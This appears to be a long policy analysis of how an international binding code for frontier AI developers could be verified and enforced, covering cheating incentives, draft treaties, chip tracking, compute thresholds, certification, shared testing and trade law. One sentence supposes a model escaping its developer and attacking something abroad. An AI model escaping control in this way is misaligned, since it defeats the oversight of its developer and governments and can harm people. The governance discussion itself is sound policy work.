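A binding code for frontier developers is still a long way off. Its supporters would first need a group of governments willing to open negotiations, and the September call is only for UN members to "explore" a new institution. The code lacks the formal mandate that even the stalled UN treaty on business and human rights has had since 2014. Governments did finish the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but they did so by letting each country decide how to treat private companies, a question that a code for developers would have to settle.

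Incident reporting may be the best place to start. The leaders behind the September call, the signatories in Paris, Altman and Amodei all support it, and nuclear safety offers an encouraging precedent. Only five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It entered into force a month later. The treaty did not regulate reactor construction, so states with nuclear industries could accept it without giving up much.

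AI incidents would be harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents. Monitors in Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but a foreign government may have no sign that a model has escaped in California until it attacks something. Because the developer usually knows first, a treaty on AI incidents would work only if each country required its companies to report incidents to their home government quickly. California and the EU already require this of some developers, so American companies could comply without much extra work.

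An agreement on testing would take longer, because governments would have to decide what counts as passing and who may see the model. The United States and its companies accept outside audits as long as each company chooses its auditor, while the leaders behind the September call want independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. A binding code would require Washington to stop insisting that companies choose their own auditors, and Beijing to accept evaluators it does not control.

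## What would a binding code for AI developers need to be enforced?

Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed to let outsiders examine their most capable models, five conditions would have to hold before anyone could enforce the agreement. The states where the developers are based would have to join. The duties would have to be precise enough for everyone to recognise a breach. Each member would need a national law that binds its companies. Members would need a way to detect breaches in other countries. Finally, a state that broke the agreement or stayed outside it would have to lose more than it gained.

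The last condition matters most, because a government that profits from cheating has little reason to help with the other four.

### Why both sides would be tempted to cheat

Suppose the United States and China are each deciding whether to restrain their developers. Restraint by either country makes accidents and attacks less likely. Say this benefit is worth 4 to each country, and a country that restrains its developers loses 6 in sales and military advantage. If both do so, each gains 4 from its own restraint and 4 from the other's, loses 6, and ends up with 2.

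| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 2 each | United States −2, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China −2 | 0 each |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint, worth 2 to each, to a race, worth 0. But the United States gets 4 instead of 2 by racing if China holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race.

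Suppose a side that cheats suffers a penalty *t* with probability *q*. If the other side restrains itself, cheating is worth 4 − *qt* on average and restraint is worth 2, so restraint is the better choice only if *qt* is more than 2. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty must exceed 10. If they catch four in five, it need only exceed 2.5. Better verification therefore permits a smaller penalty, which matters because nobody can easily impose a large one on the United States or China.

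The simplest penalty is for the other side to start racing again. The cheat's payoff then falls from 4 to 0, so *t* is 4 and the chance of detection must exceed one half. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a more detailed game with different payoffs, in which a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But at that level, a government that cheats anyway goes undetected about two times in three.

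Inspectors also have to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's main example, the leading country has stopped developing more capable models, and a rival six months behind secretly continues. At the start of the pause, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. After two years it needs less than six, because both countries have kept adding computing power. Inspectors must therefore work faster and at greater expense as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement too expensive from the start.

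Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but they point to a weakness in any code that freezes models while letting countries keep building data centres.

### If racing looks dangerous

So far, racing carries no danger for the country that does it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race similarly, assuming that governments care more about being ahead of a rival than about safety because defeat by the rival seems more immediate than losing control of AI.

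*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls the race a "trust dilemma". It argues that racing raises the risk of a great-power war or a loss of control so much that restraint is in each country's own interest.

Suppose a race exposes both countries to an expected loss of 3, whether one or both are racing. If China holds back, the United States gets 2 from holding back and 1 from racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If China races, the United States gets −5 from holding back and −3 from racing, so it races too. Each country does best by doing what the other does. Inspectors are still useful, but mainly to reassure each government that the other has stopped.

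In general, if a government expects to lose *h* from a race and faces an expected penalty of *qt*, it does better to match the other government's restraint when *h* + *qt* is more than 2. A government that puts *h* at 1 therefore needs only half the expected penalty of one that puts it at 0. But both governments have to see the danger. President Trump's stated aim of staying ahead in AI suggests that the United States either thinks *h* is low or trusts its own companies to keep control.

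Verification can also reduce how much a party gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified agreement would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

### Making it costly to stay out

Penalties for members don't apply to a developer's home state if it never joins the treaty. Because no world government can force countries to join, the economist Scott Barrett argued that environmental treaties must be "self-enforcing": each country must be better off inside the treaty than outside it, and the members must be better off as a group.

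Few treaties meet this standard. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, draws on Barrett's work to describe a "small coalition paradox". As more countries agree to cut emissions together, each has to cut more and is more tempted to leave and still benefit from the others' cuts. In a simple model with ten identical countries, the only stable groups are pairs, and the average price on carbon is a fifth of what it should be.

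Nordhaus proposed a club that penalises outsiders. Its members would set a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and put a tariff of perhaps 2% on everything they import from countries that stay out. In the model, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside. Low tariffs are enough to attract most countries as long as the carbon price is no higher than about $50 a ton. (The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, cites a tariff of 3% for the $25 price.)

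Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, but these tariffs would benefit the members, so the threat is credible. However, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and wants trade law changed to forbid them from doing so. The United States has already threatened tariffs over much milder European rules.

A coalition of just the United States and China could cover the leading frontier AI developers, and two is the stable coalition size in Nordhaus's simple model. But the tariff looks far too weak to enforce a code. A national loss of $10 billion a year is less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Revenue and national losses aren't directly comparable, but a government that thinks AI will decide its security would not give up its lead to avoid a loss of that size.

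Iverson (2024) extended the idea to a two-tier club, in which outer countries must match a fraction of the inner group's carbon price or face tariffs. The stable inner group consists of the United States and the EU. An AI club modelled on this would still need a home state in its inner group.

### Three draft codes

Besides imposing tariffs, members could penalise outsiders by withholding something that countries cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips. Belfield (2024) proposes a system based on this approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set standards for national regulators and check that they met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export the best AI chips to any country without a certified regulator. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits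 nuclear exports to countries that accept international safeguards.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make it pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

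The strictest text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from a new international agency. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into sites that the agency monitors. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

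| Draft | Trigger | Duty | Inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | A computing threshold that safety institutes set and revise | Audits of models, security and management; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes for models, accredited private auditors for the rest | None specified; each state enforces the rules at home |
| If Anyone Builds It | Training above 10^22 operations; clusters above 16 H100s | Advance approval, and a ban above 10^24 operations; chips kept in declared sites | A new international agency | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |
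| Belfield | About 10^26 operations, rising over time | Risk assessment before training, better security, tests before release | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | No advanced chips |

The strictest draft also defines a breach most clearly, as using more than 10^24 operations to train a model. But that limit would also cover models that have done little harm, such as DeepSeek's V3, which used more than three times as many operations.

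"Unacceptable risk" is closer to what governments care about, but it is much harder to judge. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute does not think its tests can certify a model as safe. They also cite an argument that the tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. A model that cannot answer questions about viruses probably won't help anyone make one, but one that can may still be no use to an amateur. If an American institute passed a model and a Chinese institute failed it, the treaty would need a way to settle the dispute.

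The institutes might not be able to test the same models. The deepest tests require security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other members would then have to accept its results. China, for example, would have to trust an American agency's judgement of American models, which is close to having no verification.

All three drafts depend on national law. In the United States, Congress would have to give a regulator the power to stop a training run. In China, regulators answer to the same leadership that promotes the AI industry, and local officials may protect a successful company. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An international agency would therefore need to inspect laboratories itself as well as read government reports.

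Belfield's penalty has practical advantages. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are top AI chips, and six companies could supply the information for a first registry. Stockpiling would offer little protection because chips go out of date within a few years. But the penalty is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because American companies design the leading chips and China already faces American export controls. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, though the agreement would give China a route to better chips if it accepted verification.

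Some allies do have leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. Belfield notes that allies could withhold the machines and chips in a dispute, but doubts that Asian allies would, because they rely on the United States for defence.

### What inspectors could find

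*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: watching the chips that governments have declared, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

Declared chips are the easiest to check. Inspectors can count them, install tamper-proof cameras, measure their electricity use, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

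Inspectors can also learn too much. Gan cites research explaining that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a country is complying can also expose its military secrets. For example, an inspector who confirms that a defence ministry's data centre is not training a banned model may discover what the ministry uses it for.

New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the specialised memory they need. Members could record each chip's movements from the factory to the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways of checking that exported chips are still where they should be. It rates visits as highly reliable but invasive, and video inspections as less reliable. A newer idea is to ask an owner at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler could not do. The United States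 could try these methods in its existing export controls before any treaty depended on them.

Hidden chips are the main obstacle to enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but roughly a million chips could be unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips, although it did not look for smaller sites.

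Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

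How much a hidden site matters depends on the code's threshold. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 1,000 H100s would need about a month to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the strictest draft, and eight years to reach 10^26. A hidden site of that size, which satellites would probably miss, could therefore break the strict limit quickly but could not realistically break the looser one. The strictest draft addresses this by requiring governments to declare much smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 operations. But inspectors would then have to find clusters that fit in an ordinary room.

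The draft would also let a majority of the agency's 15-member council order surprise visits. The host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows several days. Even 24 hours may be too long, because although a company can't move 10,000 chips overnight, it can easily copy a model elsewhere and delete the original.

### Thresholds that go out of date

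Computing thresholds also become less useful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take 10^24 one to four years from now. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then train it in a month.

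Efficiency can also vary between models released at almost the same time. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training computation of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. A training computation threshold set between the two would have covered only Grok 4.

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as another way around training thresholds. Regulators could count this computation too, but that measure would go out of date in the same way.

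One response is to treat the threshold as a first filter. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add other measures. A code could, for instance, also cover any model that passed a hacking test, however little computation went into it. This would help with models that developers declare but would not help inspectors find a small secret project.

To slow gains in efficiency, the strictest draft would let its agency ban research into more efficient training and would require governments to punish anyone who carried it out. The agency could also interview researchers and track where they worked. These powers follow from the drafters' belief that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but enforcing the ban means policing ideas, which are far easier to hide than chips. In the United States, it would also raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled. In 1979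 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Any code would need a quick way to change its numerical thresholds without a new ratification. Some researchers want a yearly review, while others think thresholds may need to change every couple of months. Under the strictest draft, the agency's head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

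That is much faster than the six months' notice under the Montreal Protocol, but the United States would probably object to the voting rules. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no vetoes. A quorum is ten members and decisions need a majority of those voting, so six governments could tighten the limit for everyone. A home state might more readily accept a system like the one for oil tankers, in which a change takes effect unless enough members object. It could also insist that the treaty set a range within which the agency may move the threshold.

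### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that governments could negotiate any of this in time. The United States and the Soviet Union talked on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency was more than a decade old before it had its model agreement on inspections. By the estimates above, almost any computing threshold written at the start of a nine-year negotiation would be useless by the end.

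Supporters reply that the two home states could begin without everyone else. Governments could also agree on a framework first and add detailed protocols later, with a deadline for each, but the framework would not bind developers to anything until protocols were added. Scholefield and colleagues list steps that need no treaty and would save time later, such as audits of developers' security and a duty on cloud companies to identify their large customers. They concede, however, that governments may act only after a serious accident.

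A government could also sign the code and still run a secret project. Satellites and chip registries would miss some of these projects, so inspectors would also need insiders willing to talk. The strictest draft of the code would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that kept them silent. A secret project would also need scarce experts. In 2025 the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a large budget. If a dozen of them disappeared from public life, foreign intelligence services would probably notice.

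Under the incentive model, inspectors do not have to find every project, as long as the expected penalty is greater than the gain. This works reasonably well for a rule on testing, because a government gains little by secretly skipping a test. It is much less reassuring for a ban on the most dangerous models, where one project that succeeds undetected could be the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

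Critics also worry about how much power the inspectors would have. An agency that knew the location of every large cluster and could order it switched off would be valuable to any government that gained control of it. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Countries that buy many chips but have no strong AI regulator, such as Saudi Arabia, might resent it.

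More troubling still, the strictest draft would let a member with "credible evidence" of a banned project sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The draft calls this self-defence and forbids using it to seize territory or overthrow a government. But the council would review the attack only afterwards, and a treaty cannot take away a non-member's right under international law not to be attacked. A nuclear-armed state might also fight back, so the threat of attack is hardly credible against the United States or China.

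A more modest code would be less open to abuse. Some proposals would let a single international laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else, but Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption. Inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and report their findings, and each government would decide on penalties. This would limit the agency's power, but a home state could then ignore a report on its own developer unless other members were willing to penalize that state.

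## Can a treaty and national laws work together?

Treaty members can use their own import and export laws to penalise a country that ignores an inspector's report. Researchers have suggested several ways to combine international and national rules. An international body could certify countries, regulators could accept each other's tests, or a parliament could write a law that other countries can join later.

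### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet the organisation's standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Similarly, American aviation officials already assess whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly. If it doesn't, its airlines can't start new routes to the United States.

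Suppose Canada has a certificate and the United States does not. A developer in Toronto wants to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, so it applies to the Canadian regulator for a licence and describes its data, training method and chips. It can rent those chips only from a licensed data centre. Once the developer or an outside evaluator has tested the model, the regulator decides how the developer may release it. The developer can then sell the model to the machine-tool maker in Stuttgart, because Germany admits AI from certified countries.

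The international organisation checks Canada's regulator, not the company, so the company's technical secrets can stay in Canada. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

A developer in California may test its model more thoroughly than the Toronto company does, but it can't sell the model in Germany because the United States has no certificate. The ban also covers products made with the model, so a Brazilian firm that builds design software on it loses its German customers too. The Californian developer can move its training to a certified country or persuade Congress to pass a suitable law. Certification therefore gives companies a reason to lobby for regulation at home, but it also punishes careful companies for their government's inaction.

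Customs officers could not enforce much of this ban. They can turn back a shipment of machines, but they can't tell which model an engineer in São Paulo used to design them. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would work best on chips and on API sales by well-known companies.

Under a stricter version, a country would lose its certificate if it failed to enforce the bans. Governments usually hesitate to punish an offender because each hopes another will take on the burden. Here, a French government that wanted to spare an American supplier would first have to get the rules changed. But if one large market left, others might follow.

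### One test for several countries

Regulators could also cooperate by accepting each other's test results, without banning any products. Suppose Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU all require a test of a model's hacking ability. A developer would normally have to arrange five tests. Under mutual recognition, Japan's institute could run the test and the other four regulators would accept its report. Each regulator could still decide for itself whether to allow the model, so Australia might refuse one that Japan allowed.

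Regulators need to trust foreign inspectors before they rely on them, and building that trust can take years. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only began doing so in 2017, after assessing each other's inspectorates.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, suggests an easier first step, agreeing on what every test report must contain. Each report would identify the exact model version, the testers' access to it, their methods and statistics, and the dangers they looked for. An Australian regulator could then read a report written for the EU and decide whether to repeat the test. Neither Australia nor the EU would have to adopt the other's safety standard.

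Full recognition also has a scientific problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that test results apply outside the specific settings tested. If five regulators rely on one flawed test, all five will miss the same danger. Christoph therefore wants a common reporting format but a variety of testing methods.

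Incident reports are easier to share than test results, because a regulator can act on a warning without accepting anyone else's judgement about safety. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute exchange incident reports, with a guide explaining how their definitions of an incident differ. It recommends keeping tests involving national security separate. If other test results were shared, a developer might stop volunteering its models for testing in Britain, because the results could lead to an EU fine.

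### What governments share so far

The government institutes that test AI share methods, but they have not announced that they will accept each other's results. Their international network has ten members, including the EU, Britain, Kenya and the United States, but not China. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance, which is meant to make evaluations easier to compare, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The EU's AI Office helped run the network's joint cybersecurity tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

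Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. In May 2026 it agreed to share information and research with Australia, and in November to exchange testing practices with Norway. An October agreement with Canada comes closest to mutual recognition. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists coordinated evaluations and joint work on technical standards. But none of these agreements requires a government to admit a model because its partner has tested it.

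Differences between national laws are another obstacle. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied define which models their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. A developer could therefore have to file a report on a model in one country but not in another. Britain has few incident reports to share with the EU because it is still considering a law that would require them, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

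The home state can also stop the tests. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Americans relented in October, and the institute began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

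Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute had no legal power to insist on testing. If twenty countries relied on its reports, one request from Washington could leave them all without a test.

### A national law that others can join

A national law can make testing compulsory and still allow international cooperation. In December 2024 the British government was preparing a frontier AI bill, though it has since decided to seek international principles first. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, recommended that the law rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but let Britain act directly in an emergency.

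If Parliament forbade companies to sell the most capable models in Britain until an approved evaluator had tested them, the same law could let a minister approve foreign regulators whose tests are as effective as British ones. A Californian developer whose model had passed a test in Seoul could then send the Korean report to London instead of having the model tested again. The minister would review each approval regularly and withdraw it if the foreign regulator became careless.

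For emergencies, Caputo and colleagues suggest covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. This resembles the test in the Intel case but does not require the effects to be immediate. Britain could therefore act more easily against a model that might cause a disaster at some unknown date, though other governments would have more reason to object.

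Courts may also strike down a decision to recognise foreign rules. EU law makes it easier to send personal data to countries whose privacy protection the European Commission considers adequate. The Court of Justice struck down two such decisions about the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A British minister who approved a weak foreign regulator to please an ally could face a similar legal challenge.

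Parliament could also pass a strict rule that takes effect only when other countries adopt it. For example, a developer might have to delay a model for six months if the model failed a test, but only once the EU and four other countries had passed the same rule. Britain would then not risk driving developers away by being the only country with such a rule.

Connecticut tried this in 2013 with a law on labelling genetically modified food. The law would take effect only after four other states had passed similar laws. At least one had to border Connecticut, and those in the Northeast had to have a combined population of more than 20 million. These conditions were still unmet in 2016, when Congress overrode state labelling laws.

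If such a clause makes each country's law wait until the others' laws are in force, none of them will ever start. The clause should count laws that other parliaments have passed, including those not yet in effect.

Britain's proposed Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Its sponsor, Alex Sobel, meant it as a first step towards international rules. The government refused to support it, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill could have included a clause delaying the ban until other countries joined. This would have answered the worry that British companies would be the only ones to stop, but it would also have made the ban less urgent.

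### Many rules or one weak rule

Separate national tests can waste a lot of time. Suppose ten governments each want outside evaluators to test every new model, the first for 5 days, the second for 10, and so on up to 50. If each insists on its own test, the developer has to provide 275 days of access. If all ten must agree on a single test, the government that wants 5 days can refuse anything longer. A 5-day test would save the developer 270 days, but people in the strictest country would lose 45 of the 50 days of testing their government wanted.

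A common minimum is a reasonable compromise. The ten governments might share a 25-day test, and any government that wanted 50 days could add 25 of its own. Trager and colleagues suggest that close allies could set stricter standards on top of a global minimum. A common minimum works for testing because a developer can take another test, but it doesn't help when one country requires a developer to hand over its test results and another forbids it.

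Governments may also use common rules to protect their own companies. Lancieri warns that governments use AI regulation to promote national interests and that companies try to capture the rules. Canada and France, for instance, could push a club to require expensive paperwork that Cohere and Mistral already produce and that a cheap foreign competitor does not. Companies also help design these institutions. Two of the twelve people who wrote the certification proposal worked at Microsoft.

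Trager and colleagues would give seats on the organisation's board to independent experts and countries without frontier developers. Publishing the rules and letting developers based in any country take the test would make favouritism easier to spot. The members would also need to monitor their evaluators, since NPR found potential conflicts of interest between outside evaluators and the AI companies they assess.

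### Does certification need the United States?

Certification appears to depend on the same home states that refuse a treaty. If the United States were not certified, members would have to give up American models, which no middle power can replace. Members would therefore be tempted to certify the United States even if it did not qualify.

The best reply is that the United States would not have to ratify anything. Congress could pass a law for its own reasons, American officials would inspect American companies, and the organisation would judge the results. This is closer to the American government's view that elected representatives should make the rules for their own people. But Congress would still have to act, and until it did, a complete ban on American AI would probably hurt the members at least as much as the United States. Certification may be easier for the United States to accept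 than a global regulator, but that doesn't help market states to begin without the United States.

### Would trade law forbid the bans?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a country from favouring one member's goods over similar goods from another, or its own goods over similar imports. Services, which probably include access to a model through an API, have similar rules, but the ban on favouring local suppliers covers only the types of services a country has listed. Trager and colleagues note that lawyers still debate how these rules apply to AI. If they apply, refusing a model from California while admitting a similar one from Toronto would look like discrimination.

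A government can defend such a ban as necessary to protect human life or health if it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext to protect its own industry. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI bans to pass this test if they reduce risk and follow internationally agreed standards.

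That seems optimistic for a ban based on a developer's country. If the Californian model had passed the same test as the Toronto one, judges would ask why Germany still refused it.

The United States lost a very similar case in 1998 over its ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but rejected how the United States applied it. The United States had excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats used nets that let turtles escape, and it had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. It then began accepting other countries' programmes that worked as well as its own, and negotiated with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban.

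An AI ban would therefore be easier to defend if a developer could qualify by passing the test, even when its home country was not certified. But the developer would then have less reason to lobby its own government, and that lobbying was the main advantage of certifying countries.

WTO rules also let governments take action they consider necessary for their essential security. But in 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges can check whether the situation is one the exception covers, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A routine ban on untested models would probably not qualify.

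A government that loses at the WTO may not have to change its law. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019, so the losing side can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. American tariffs are a more immediate danger than a WTO ruling to a country that bans American models.

### Would rival blocs form?

If one group of countries banned uncertified AI, China could certify its own partners and shut out the first group's models. A country such as Kenya might then have to choose between the two groups. American and Chinese AI diplomacy is already diverging, according to Brookings, and some of the new proposals would leave China out. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has talked to other G7 governments about creating an AI safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety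 organization*).

The best answer is to admit any country that meets the published standards, whatever its political system. Chatham House points out that the governments behind the September call include non-democracies, such as the United Arab Emirates, as well as democracies. Mutual recognition is less likely than certification to divide the world, because a country that accepts its partners' tests can still buy Chinese models that have passed its own tests. Beijing could still see an open club as hostile if most of the excluded products were Chinese.

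### What could start without Washington or Beijing

Market states could begin with mutual recognition once each had passed a law requiring tests and incident reports. This would require only a few countries and no treaty.

Developers would also be more willing to comply if countries pooled their markets. Suppose ten countries are each worth $500 million in profit to a developer, and a test costs $50 million. If each country required its own test, testing would cost 10% of the profit. If all ten accepted the same test, it would cost 1%, and a developer that refused would risk losing $5 billion instead of $500 million.

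The American government might tolerate this if members let it test models first. In September the White House asked companies only to delay British access until after an American review. Members could therefore schedule their test between that review and the model's release in their own markets. If the American government still blocked access, members could keep the model off their markets, but they would lose the use of it.

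The arrangement would cover models that American and Chinese developers sell in the member countries, but not models they use only internally. It also would not let inspectors check how a company in Texas protects its model from theft.

It would also have little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that gives its model away. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering such developers free tests and safety certificates. A laboratory that wanted European companies to adopt its model might accept, but one that knew its model would fail could publish it untested.
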